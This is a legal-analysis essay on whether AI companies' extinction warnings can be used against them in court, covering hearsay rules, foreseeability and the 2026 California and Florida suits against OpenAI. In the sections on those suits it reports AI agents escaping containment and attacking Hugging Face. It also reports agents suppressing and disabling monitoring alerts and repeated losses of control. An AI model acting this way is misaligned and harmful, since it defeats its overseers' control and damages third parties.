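Many judges once excluded statements by employees like the maintenance man unless the employer had authorized them to speak, which it usually hadn't. The treatise section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Under the old approach, the injured person could not use this against the trucking company. As Tomasik (2013) points out in *Gossiping Agents and the Hearsay Rule*, few employers hire anyone to make damaging statements, so the old test kept out a lot of useful evidence. The federal employee route exists to let such evidence in. Tomasik describes a scaffold that fell from the 42nd floor of a Chicago skyscraper in 2002 and killed bystanders. The building's owner said it had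 had no idea of any danger, but on a tape made a few months earlier, its construction manager compared the work to building a Pinto, a Ford car notorious for its fuel tank.

### A wolf, a note and no eyewitness

A plaintiff who uses the employee route does not have to show that the employee saw what the statement describes. The leading case is *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc.* (1978), in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a note about a wolf.

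In March 1973 a boy named Daniel, who was not quite four, walked past the home of Kenneth Poos, the director of education at a wolf research centre. Poos was keeping a young wolf called Sophie there because he took her to schools to teach children about wolves. Sophie had a reputation for being gentle, but she was on a chain because she had jumped the fence the evening before and attacked a beagle. A neighbour heard screams and saw from his window that the boy was on his back with the wolf straddling him, but nobody saw a bite. Poos was out. When he came home he talked to the people there, and within an hour he had left a note on the door of the centre's president: "Sophie bit a child that came in our back yard."

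The note may well have been wrong. An expert on wolves thought a bite would have crushed the boy's flesh and that his cuts came from something else. Parallel scars on his thigh seemed to match the barbs on the fence, and his father said Daniel had indicated that he had gone under the fence. The trial judge excluded the note, a similar remark that Poos made to the president later that day, and the minutes of a board meeting that mentioned the bite, because the people who made these statements had no first-hand knowledge. The jury found for the defence.

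The appeals court ordered a new trial. Poos's words counted against the centre because looking after Sophie was part of his job and he still had that job when he wrote the note. It didn't matter that he had seen nothing and had told only his boss. The minutes could count against the centre, because its directors had authority to record their conclusions, but not against Poos, who had not attended the meeting. The judges still let the exclusion of the minutes stand because the minutes added so little. At the start of their opinion the judges called all three items "statements against interest", though their decision didn't depend on whether the note had harmed anyone's interests.

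Like Poos, an executive who predicts extinction states a conclusion about something he did not witness. After the wolf case, a federal court is unlikely to exclude a forecast for that reason alone. The company would have to persuade the jury that the executive was guessing.

A company could also invoke Federal Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Tomasik describes a 2009 case in which an injured man named Mister wanted to use an investigator's report against a railway. His lawyer argued that anything in such a report should be admitted, however absurd. The appeals court upheld the report's exclusion under Rule 403. AI companies would surely argue that talk of everyone dying inflames a jury. That argument is weaker when a judge decides without a jury, as with claims under California's Unfair Competition Law.

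### California asks who had authority to speak

California never enacted the federal rule on employees' statements. California's *Evidence Code section 1222*, whose wording dates from 1965, covers only statements by a person "authorized by the party to make a statement or statements for ..." on the subject. In a 2003 memorandum, the California Law Revision Commission discussed a professor's proposal to replace four neighbouring sections with something like the federal rule. All four are still listed in the code's *Exceptions to the Hearsay Rule* (2026).

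In *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.* (1997), the California Court of Appeal considered how much authority a speaker needs for a statement to count against the company. In 1990, a vice-president, Herb Craft, came out of a meeting with the company's president and called some of his managers into a conference room. According to one of them, Craft said that a founder of Mitsubishi's American businesses had talked of replacing managers over 40 with younger, more aggressive ones, and that the president had agreed. The company laid off George O'Mary later that year, and he sued for age discrimination. The trial judge called the evidence "hearsay of the worst order" and kept it from the jury.

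The appeal judges decided that the jury should have heard Craft's statement. They wrote that authority can be implied, and that a court has to consider the employee's usual powers, how the statement relates to them, and the purpose for which a party offers it. They refused to say that a vice-president's title alone let him make admissions for the company. But vice-presidents do pass company policy down to their managers, and Craft had done so on company time in a company conference room. The judges contrasted him with the superintendent in a 1903 case who prepared a grower's prunes for sale and told a customer that some were not "merchantable". His remark did not count against the grower, because selling prunes was not his job.

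In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), the California Court of Appeal moved the state closer to the federal rule. A couple with an unreliable pickup truck used Ford's internal emails to show that the company knew parts of the engine were failing at excessive rates. The court rejected Ford's objection that remarks between its own employees could not count against it. The judges acknowledged that section 1222 looks like the old speaking-authority rule, but they read a 2002 California Supreme Court decision as bringing it closer to the modern one. They said a job title is enough by itself only for high-ranking people, and that for anyone lower down the plaintiff has to prove what the job involved. The emails of the director of Ford's North American diesel programme were admissible because witnesses testified that his job was to resolve that engine's problems.

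California still has a stricter test than the federal courts. In the Ford case, the California Court of Appeal quoted the Supreme Court's statement that an agent's declarations "of his own authority", made apart from any act for the employer, do not bind the employer. It also cited a case against the drug company Novartis, in which a speaker's title, director of regulatory affairs, did not show that he had authority to admit that nobody had determined a product to be safe. A California plaintiff also can't use the statement itself to prove the speaker's position. The Ford director's email signature gave his title, but the plaintiffs needed other evidence that he held it. A federal judge considers the statement as evidence of the speaker's job, but it isn't enough alone.

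Federal courts use the federal rules of evidence even when the claim arises under California law. Whether an employee's post about extinction can be used as evidence might therefore depend on whether the case is in state or federal court, even within San Francisco.

### Warnings older than the companies

The table gives a likely ruling on each warning, assuming that a plaintiff offers it to prove that the danger is real.

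| Warning | Offered against | Federal courts | California courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's blog post, February 2015 | OpenAI | No, unless he reaffirmed it as chief executive | Same |
| Musk's "demon" remark, October 2014 | xAI or its successor | Almost certainly no | Almost certainly no |
| Signatures on the 2023 statement | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes; Google slightly less certain | Same |
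| DeepMind research paper | Google | Yes | Probably, with proof of the authors' duties |
| Coxon's posts, September 2026 | Anthropic | No, except for any part that Anthropic adopted | Same |
| Hubinger's post, September 2026 | Anthropic | Probably yes | Uncertain |

Altman wrote his post ten months before OpenAI existed, so he could not have been its employee or authorised speaker. If a plaintiff sued Altman personally, the post would count against him as his own statement, however old it was, but the San Francisco plaintiffs have sued the company. His line about the end of the world also predates OpenAI, so they have the same difficulty with it.

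Adoption may solve the problem. ControlAI says that Altman stood by his view in a later interview. If a recording confirms this, a plaintiff can offer the question and answer together as a statement by OpenAI's chief executive on OpenAI's central subject. Federal and California courts would both probably accept it. The plaintiff would then be proving what Altman believed at the time of the interview, and would not need the famous 2015 sentence.

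Musk's remark is a harder case. He founded xAI in 2023, nine years after he talked of "summoning the demon," and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. Musk was already chief executive of SpaceX in 2014, so a plaintiff might argue that the remark counts against that company. But SpaceX built rockets then, and Musk was giving his personal guess about another industry, which seems outside the scope of his job there.

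A federal amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024 covers a party whose claim, defence or potential liability is "directly derived" from the person who made a statement, or from that person's employer. If the statement would have counted against that person or employer, it now counts against the successor too. The committee's main example is an estate that sues over injuries to someone who has died. The dead person's statements count against the estate just as they would have counted against that person in life. The committee thought the hearsay rule should not treat a successor better than it would have treated the original party.

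But xAI is not Musk's legal successor. Any liability it has comes from systems it built itself, and a founder's old opinions don't pass to the company. California's section 1224, which covers successors, would probably lead to the same result, since xAI took over no liability of Musk's.

The amendment could matter for what Musk said later, while he was running xAI. If SpaceX's AI arm inherited xAI's liabilities, his remarks from before the transfer would count against it. The amendment would not cover statements he made for xAI after the transfer, because the Federal Rules of Evidence committee limited it to statements made before the rights or obligations changed hands. But by then he might be speaking for SpaceX directly. Axios reports that Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 percent. If a plaintiff can show that he gave that figure as head of xAI, it is much better evidence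 than his earlier remark about the demon.

### The signatures and the research paper

The Center for AI Safety wrote the 2023 statement, and the executives adopted it by signing. OpenAI or Anthropic might reply that its chief executive signed as a private citizen and that his title only identified him. That reply seems weak. In the Ford case, the California Court of Appeal cited with approval a decision that a chief of police could speak for his city about his officers' conduct, and the dangers of AI are at least as close to the daily work of an AI company's chief executive as officers' conduct is to a police chief's.

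Hassabis raises a small extra question because he heads a laboratory owned by Google, and the defendant is Google itself. In the Mitsubishi case, the California Court of Appeal accepted that someone who spoke for the Japanese parent could make admissions that counted against its American subsidiary, because the parent had the right to dictate the subsidiary's policy. A laboratory has no such power over its owner, so the plaintiff would have to show that Google had made Hassabis responsible for AI and let him speak about it, which should not be difficult. The statement does not help a plaintiff against Meta, because none of Meta's leaders signed it, and it gives no probability or date that a plaintiff could use against any company.

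Against Google, the San Francisco plaintiffs rely instead on the DeepMind paper. It is easier to use under the federal rule than most interviews, because employees wrote it and writing about advanced AI was their job. A plaintiff could also argue that Google authorised the paper by letting it appear under the laboratory's name.

The plaintiff should probably win in California too, but would need evidence from outside the paper of what the authors' duties were. The line under the title naming their employer has the same weakness as the email signature at Ford. Testimony that Google reviews its researchers' papers before publication would help a great deal. Any passage that only repeats an outsider's forecast raises a separate problem, because the outsider does not work for Google. In the wolf case, the Eighth Circuit distinguished Poos's own assertion from a report beginning "I was told that".

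### The September posts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon had come from OpenAI only a few months earlier. In seven posts Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was no marketing stunt, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

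Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both at length. Hubinger leads work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, gave his 10 percent estimate, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

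Coxon's posts have the widest audience but are the weakest legally. The federal rule on employees' statements covers only those made during employment, and he opened by saying he had resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday, while other reports say Tuesday, but the exact hour his employment formally ended would matter more. If Anthropic still employed him when he posted, a plaintiff could at least argue that the rule applies, though Anthropic would reply that a pretraining researcher's job did not include judging the conduct of two companies. The interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took place the next day and has the same problem. As for California law, Coxon had no apparent authority to speak for Anthropic even before he left.

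Coxon could be much more valuable as a witness. He would testify under oath and answer the companies' questions, and he could describe what executives had told him in private. Those remarks would count against the executives' own company if they made them while employed there and about matters within their jobs. It would not matter that they were talking to a colleague, because the courts in both the wolf case and the Ford case rejected that objection. Coxon could give the same kind of evidence about OpenAI from his time there.

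Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he posted, which makes his words far easier to use against the company. Under the federal rule, it does not matter that he wrote on social media or that nobody had asked him to. Whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is close to the centre of his job, and a judge would probably find that the odds of failure are too. His phrase "we really do earnestly believe" is less straightforward, because if "we" means his colleagues, he is partly reporting other people's beliefs. A plaintiff might then have to show who those people are and how he knows what they believe.

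A California court could rule either way on whether Hubinger's statement counts against Anthropic. He leads a team, and his sentence about the missing plan resembles the Ford director's emails about a failing engine. But the Ford director was writing to colleagues to get the engine fixed, while Hubinger was answering a former colleague in public and gave his estimate as what "I personally think". Anthropic would cite the Novartis case and perhaps the prune case. The plaintiff would want evidence that Anthropic expects its research leads to discuss these dangers publicly, or that someone there approved the post. In 2014 a California appeal court admitted a supervisor's remark about her own bias under a different hearsay exception, as a statement against her own interest, because it could have damaged her career. That exception requires the witness to be unavailable, and Hubinger can testify.

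Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic, according to Nolan. In federal court the disclaimer should make almost no difference, because the employee route applies whether or not he was speaking for the company. In California the disclaimer is good evidence that he wasn't speaking for the company.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* later quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development, and it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. Hubinger stressed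 that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that helps to build its successors.

The spokesperson neither disowned Hubinger's figure nor endorsed it. To argue that Anthropic adopted the figure by silence, a plaintiff would usually need an accusation that the company would naturally have denied, and it must be reasonably clear which facts the company conceded by staying silent. A company that answers a widely read accusation with a general defence of its record hasn't clearly conceded a 10 percent chance of extinction. The phrase "unprecedented risks" counts against Anthropic in either court system because an authorised speaker used it, though it is much vaguer than anything Hubinger wrote.

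Amodei came closer to adopting Coxon's account. paddo reports that he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As chief executive, he can adopt a statement for the company, but it is unclear from this sentence which of Coxon's claims he accepted. He might have agreed about the danger but not about the charge of irresponsibility. A lawyer questioning him under oath could ask him about each of the seven posts.

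The lawyer might not need Coxon's or Hubinger's statements, because Amodei made his own that week. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". A plaintiff could use that against Anthropic under federal or California law. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he went further and said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. A plaintiff can use that remark against Anthropic too, although Anthropic can explain that he meant other companies. Those companies can object that Amodei does not speak for them.

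## What the warnings could be used to prove in court

A plaintiff who uses a warning only to show what the company knew avoids much of the difficulty over who spoke for which company. If a plaintiff offers Altman's 2015 blog post to prove that AI could wipe out humanity, OpenAI can object that he wrote it before the company existed. But the hearsay rule doesn't exclude the post if the plaintiff offers it only to show that he had the danger in mind.

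### What notice can prove

Lawyers call this second use proof of notice. Courts generally attribute to a company what its officers know about matters within their duties, including what they learned before they took the job and still remember. So it matters much less that Altman spoke only for himself in February 2015. A jury could reasonably infer that he still remembered his warning about the greatest threat to humanity when he helped found OpenAI that December.

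Warnings from outsiders can also put a company on notice. Coxon had already left Anthropic when he accused it of gambling with people's lives, so his posts are poor evidence that the accusation is true. But Anthropic's executives could hardly deny having seen the posts, so a plaintiff could use them to show what the executives had heard by September 2026.

The dates matter because a company can't act on a warning it hasn't yet received. Coxon's posts don't show what OpenAI knew in July, when its agents attacked another company.

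A more serious problem with using the warnings to prove notice is that the danger must be real. An executive's warning may persuade a jury that the executive believed AI was dangerous, but the plaintiff needs other evidence that the belief was correct. An accident usually provides that evidence, so proof of notice is much more useful in a suit over a cyberattack that has already happened than in a suit over the risk of extinction.

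A company can ask the judge to instruct jurors to consider a warning only as evidence of what the company knew. Jurors may find this instruction hard to follow, because they would have to remember that a chief executive expected a disaster but ignore the remark when deciding how likely the disaster is.

### Foreseeability and the cost of precautions

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm. Foreseeability affects all three elements, because a defendant can't be expected to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have foreseen. A company will struggle to call an accident unforeseeable if its chief executive once described that sort of accident at a conference. But the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a warning from one unusually anxious executive doesn't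 prove foreseeability by itself.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge was ashore. Under his version, a defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L).

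Suppose a developer is testing agents that are good at hacking. Without constant monitoring, there is a 5 percent chance each year that some of them will escape and do $100 million of damage. Monitoring would cost $1.5 million a year and reduce the chance to 1 percent. That would lower the expected loss by $4 million a year, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't pay for the monitoring. But if monitoring only reduced the chance from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected saving would be $400,000 a year, and a reasonable developer could do without the monitoring.

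The two sides would probably argue mostly about P, the probability of harm. If an executive had said that agents might escape, the plaintiff could use the remark as notice, to show that the developer should have considered the possibility. If the executive had also put the chance at 5 percent, the plaintiff might want the jury to use that figure as P. But that use depends on the figure being correct, so the plaintiff would be offering the remark for its truth and would need the party admission rule.

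Hand's formula doesn't help a court choose among precautions against extinction, because it would justify almost all of them. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-million chance of them would be worth $80 billion. A negligence claim also requires harm that has already happened, and no one would be alive to sue after an extinction.

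### Knowledge in nuisance and punitive damages

In public nuisance cases, American courts commonly hold a defendant responsible if it interfered with the public's rights either intentionally or through carelessness. An interference also counts as intentional if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to result from its conduct. An executive's estimate of a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe falls short of that standard, so a plaintiff who relies on it would probably have to argue carelessness, which again depends on foreseeability and precautions.

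California courts have required more when the alleged nuisance is the way a company promoted a product. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), local governments sued three companies over lead paint in old houses. The California Court of Appeal required proof that the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the hazard this would create, not just that they should have known. That hazard, the poisoning of children by lead paint in homes, was also quite specific.

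Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, usually require still worse conduct. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code requires a plaintiff to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court said the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

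Against a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. This is often difficult, because the engineer who wrote a worrying memo may never have shown it to any of them. Suits against AI companies are unusual because the most alarming remarks come from the chief executives.

Still, a warning proves awareness more easily than disregard. Anthropic or OpenAI could show the jury its safety tests, research on controlling AI, and requests for regulation, and argue that it took the danger more seriously than most people did. The plaintiff would need evidence that someone senior knew of a particular problem and went ahead without dealing with it. The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which the California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages over the Pinto partly because Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank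 was vulnerable and managers had decided against inexpensive fixes.

### Extinction is a poor warning of anything else

A company that knows of one danger doesn't necessarily know of another. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court said that a judge deciding whether a duty exists should ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could foresee the particular injury. So the plaintiff doesn't need a memo predicting that agents would attack a certain company on a certain day. But everyone dying and a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself are different kinds of harm, with different causes and precautions.

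Florida's Supreme Court distinguished the role of foreseeability in duty from its role in causation in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which a man's trenching machine struck an underground electric cable. A defendant has a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for other people. For causation, the court looks more closely at whether the injury that occurred was a foreseeable result of that conduct. A very general warning might therefore help prove duty but be almost useless for proving causation.

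The plaintiff can reply that a warning about extinction also covers lesser dangers. An AI would presumably have to escape its developers' control before it could kill everyone, so a company that fears extinction has thought about escape. This seems right for escapes and hacking, although a remark about those specific dangers would be better evidence. It seems wrong for most of the harms that chatbots have allegedly done to their users, because someone could worry for years about a superintelligence seizing power and never consider that a chatbot might agree too readily with a lonely person.

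### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over a much more specific harm. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

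Bonta alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits also rely on. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He seeks civil penalties instead of punitive damages, so he doesn't have to prove malice.

OpenAI's old warnings help Bonta show that the company should have expected the attack, because they described the same kind of harm. He writes that OpenAI began warning almost ten years ago that people could use AI for cyberattacks, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards from them during experiments, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. If he proves those allegations, the judge or jury won't need to infer much from statements about the end of the world.

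Bonta uses OpenAI's reassurances as evidence of deception. He says the company told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The reassurances aren't hearsay either, because Bonta argues that they were false and so isn't offering them for their truth.

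The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI's later "self-serving statements" about the attack, along with press reports, have "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, and he thinks the models' apparent rebellion distracts people from that decision.

Bonta's use of "self-serving" implies that a company can help itself by calling its AI dangerous. After an accident, a company may prefer describing a new and mysterious kind of machine to admitting that it set up a test badly. The party admission rule lets Bonta use the statements whether they helped or hurt OpenAI. But he gives the court no reason to believe them merely because they sound alarming.

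Bonta's most valuable evidence may be something OpenAI said in private. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Unlike a forecast, this statement described events that had already happened to the company's own systems, so it is good evidence that they happened and also evidence that OpenAI knew about them. How far it shows notice before July depends on how many of the incidents happened before then.

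Boone writes that Bonta cites two more OpenAI publications: an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Both came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July, but Bonta can use them to argue that the danger continues and that a court should act.

OpenAI's reply may help him a little. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He meant that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, and courts consider industry custom. But a danger that every major lab has identified is harder to call unforeseeable. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. California's evidence code generally prevents a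 plaintiff from using later safeguards to prove that the earlier ones were negligent.

Bonta eventually quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" as warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning helps explain why the case is urgent, but it adds little to the proof that OpenAI should have protected Hugging Face.

### Florida's complaint and its request for an injunction

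Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI earlier, on 1 June, over different harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped violent people plan attacks, weakened its users' thinking and made teenagers dependent on it. The state also sued Altman personally, so the party admission rule lets it use his 2015 remarks against him, even though he made them before OpenAI existed.

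Florida's lawyers quote several of those remarks under a heading in which they accuse OpenAI and Altman of knowing ChatGPT's dangers and ignoring them. They quote his line about the end of the world, including the part about great companies that the San Francisco plaintiffs left out, and add that "such a cavalier attitude is no joke". They also quote his fears of an AI that designs new germs or one "that could hack into computer systems". He made the hacking remark by May 2023, more than three years before the attack on Hugging Face. That remark would be better evidence for Bonta than for Uthmeier, whose June complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's responses to people.

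OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives Florida much better evidence that the company had notice of the risk. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input with undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". That is close to what Florida says ChatGPT later did for people planning violence. The report doesn't show that OpenAI expected the model to encourage suicide, so the state would need other documents to prove that.

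Florida's lawyers base their claim of gross negligence on how OpenAI released a later model, GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI replaced months of testing with one week so that it could launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They call this a "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety, which is close to the language of Florida's statute on punitive damages. That statute bars plaintiffs from claiming punitive damages before showing some evidence for them, which is probably why the lawyers reserve the right to seek them. However, they also include punitive damages in their final list of demands.

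Florida uses extinction differently in its claim that ChatGPT is defectively designed. The Florida Attorney General writes that OpenAI and Altman know ChatGPT could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and that these dangers outweigh the product's benefits. The warnings may help show what OpenAI and Altman knew, but the comparison with benefits also requires the danger to be real. Altman's forecasts were also about superhuman AI, so the state would have to connect them to ChatGPT. In the next paragraph, the state's lawyers turn to self-harm and violence "more immediately", and they could probably make the design claim without mentioning extinction.

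OpenAI may point out that Florida accuses it of failing to warn people, yet quotes its chief executive's public warnings. That is a weak defence to the claims about teenagers, because remarks too general to give OpenAI notice that ChatGPT might encourage self-harm would also be too general to warn parents.

Uthmeier made much greater use of the warnings in September, after a federal judge had returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September he asked the state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors off ChatGPT, while the case continued. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) lists the incidents he cited, including the Hugging Face attack and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site.

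He also argued that OpenAI had in effect agreed with him. His lawyers wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*), alluding to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. Their evidence includes an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind" and a letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which call for enforced slowdowns if necessary (Slashdot, 2026, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, reproducing an Ars Technica report).

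A third use of the companies' words is as an endorsement of the remedy, though this seems weaker than the lawyers suggest. Unlike Odysseus, who asked his crew to tie him up, OpenAI has asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. A company can sensibly want everyone to slow down and still object to slowing down alone. Pusateri said roughly this to Walker and Lotz, telling them that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

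WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has "admitted it can't regulate its own technology". A recent decision by the company partly supports him. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier can call the pause a concession that the existing safeguards were inadequate for those models, and OpenAI can reply that the pause is evidence that it does regulate itself.

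The lawyers also quote Paul Christiano's warning, on joining OpenAI's board, of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Bonta attributes the same words to current and former employees. A court would need to know who wrote them and in what role before deciding whether they can be used against OpenAI. Florida's rule on employees' statements is much like the federal one, so Uthmeier could use the words more easily than Bonta if they came from people still employed at OpenAI. The industry letter has a similar problem, because many of its signatories work for other companies.

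Even if the warnings are admissible, showing that OpenAI knew of the danger can't justify the whole order. A judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely without one. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and warns that its agents could lay waste to civilisation. To stop new models on that ground, Uthmeier must persuade the judge that harm of that kind is likely. For the risk of further hacking, at least, the record of hacking incidents is much better evidence than Altman's old forecasts. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

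### Extinction and relevance in *Musk v. Altman*

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has already excluded evidence about whether AI might wipe out humanity from one trial against OpenAI, which reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, accused Altman and others of betraying its charitable purpose for profit. The judge also limited what Musk's AI expert, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, could tell the jury about the risk of extinction, which he has long warned about.

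The obstacle to Russell's testimony was relevance, not hearsay, since he was in court and OpenAI's lawyers could question him. Under Federal Rule 401, evidence is relevant only if it makes a fact that matters to the outcome more or less probable. The jury had to consider what OpenAI's founders had promised and whether they had kept their word, and the danger of the technology would not show whether they had.

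Musk had a reasonable argument for admitting some of the evidence. The founders said they feared what a profit-seeking company might do with very powerful AI, so the danger helps explain why they began with a nonprofit. But a jury can understand that the founders were afraid without hearing experts debate whether the fear was justified. A judge may also exclude relevant evidence that would mostly confuse jurors or waste their time.

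The jury did hear about money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read aloud from his diary, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint quotes an entry asking, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" This mattered at the trial because it bore on why OpenAI's leaders had changed the company, though in most discussions of AI safety it would be a minor detail beside the possible death of everyone.

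Other judges could still admit the warnings despite the ruling. If a plaintiff asks a court to stop AI development because it could kill everyone, the size of that danger is plainly relevant. Bonta's case is more like Musk's. Bonta can show that OpenAI should have contained its agents without proving anything about extinction, and OpenAI could object that evidence about extinction would only frighten the jury.

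### The comparison with tobacco

People who call the executives' warnings admissions are often thinking of the tobacco cases, in which companies' own documents helped defeat them. In the most thorough of these, *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found after a trial of about nine months that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

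In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, saying, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for the company and reported that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

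The government already had decades of medical research to prove that smoking kills people. These documents showed what the companies knew while they were telling the public something else, which helped the government prove that the false statements were fraud. The companies argued on appeal that the Constitution protected their statements as contributions to a public debate. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this in 2009, because the Constitution doesn't protect deliberate fraud.

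The AI executives' warnings differ in both respects. No research on past extinctions can confirm their forecasts the way medical research confirmed Teague's. The executives also made their most famous warnings in public, so a plaintiff can't easily accuse them of hiding the danger. Tobacco executives, by contrast, played down the danger of cigarettes when they testified before Congress in 1994.

Executives' public warnings help a company defend itself against a fraud claim because they are evidence that it didn't hide the risk. But they also help a plaintiff prove recklessness, because they are evidence that the company knew about the risk and went ahead anyway. A plaintiff who relies on the warnings would therefore do better to allege that the company carelessly or consciously endangered people than that it concealed the risk of extinction.

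The tobacco comparison fits the companies' reassurances more closely. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing while it knew that its safeguards were insufficient. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it knew, or should have known, otherwise. Both states say that the company's public account was more comforting than the facts inside the company. Coxon similarly accused executives of sounding sensible in the press while being privately afraid.

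To prove it, plaintiffs will need internal messages and test results more than old interviews. A memo from a month before the Hugging Face attack in which managers discussed a flaw in the testing environment would help Bonta more than every public remark about extinction. He complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

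## Whether the speakers had anything to lose

Internal messages would help the plaintiffs partly because people seldom write them to impress the public. An executive who issues a public warning may want something from the people who hear it. So anyone who believes the executives because they spoke against their own interests has to show what they had to lose by speaking.

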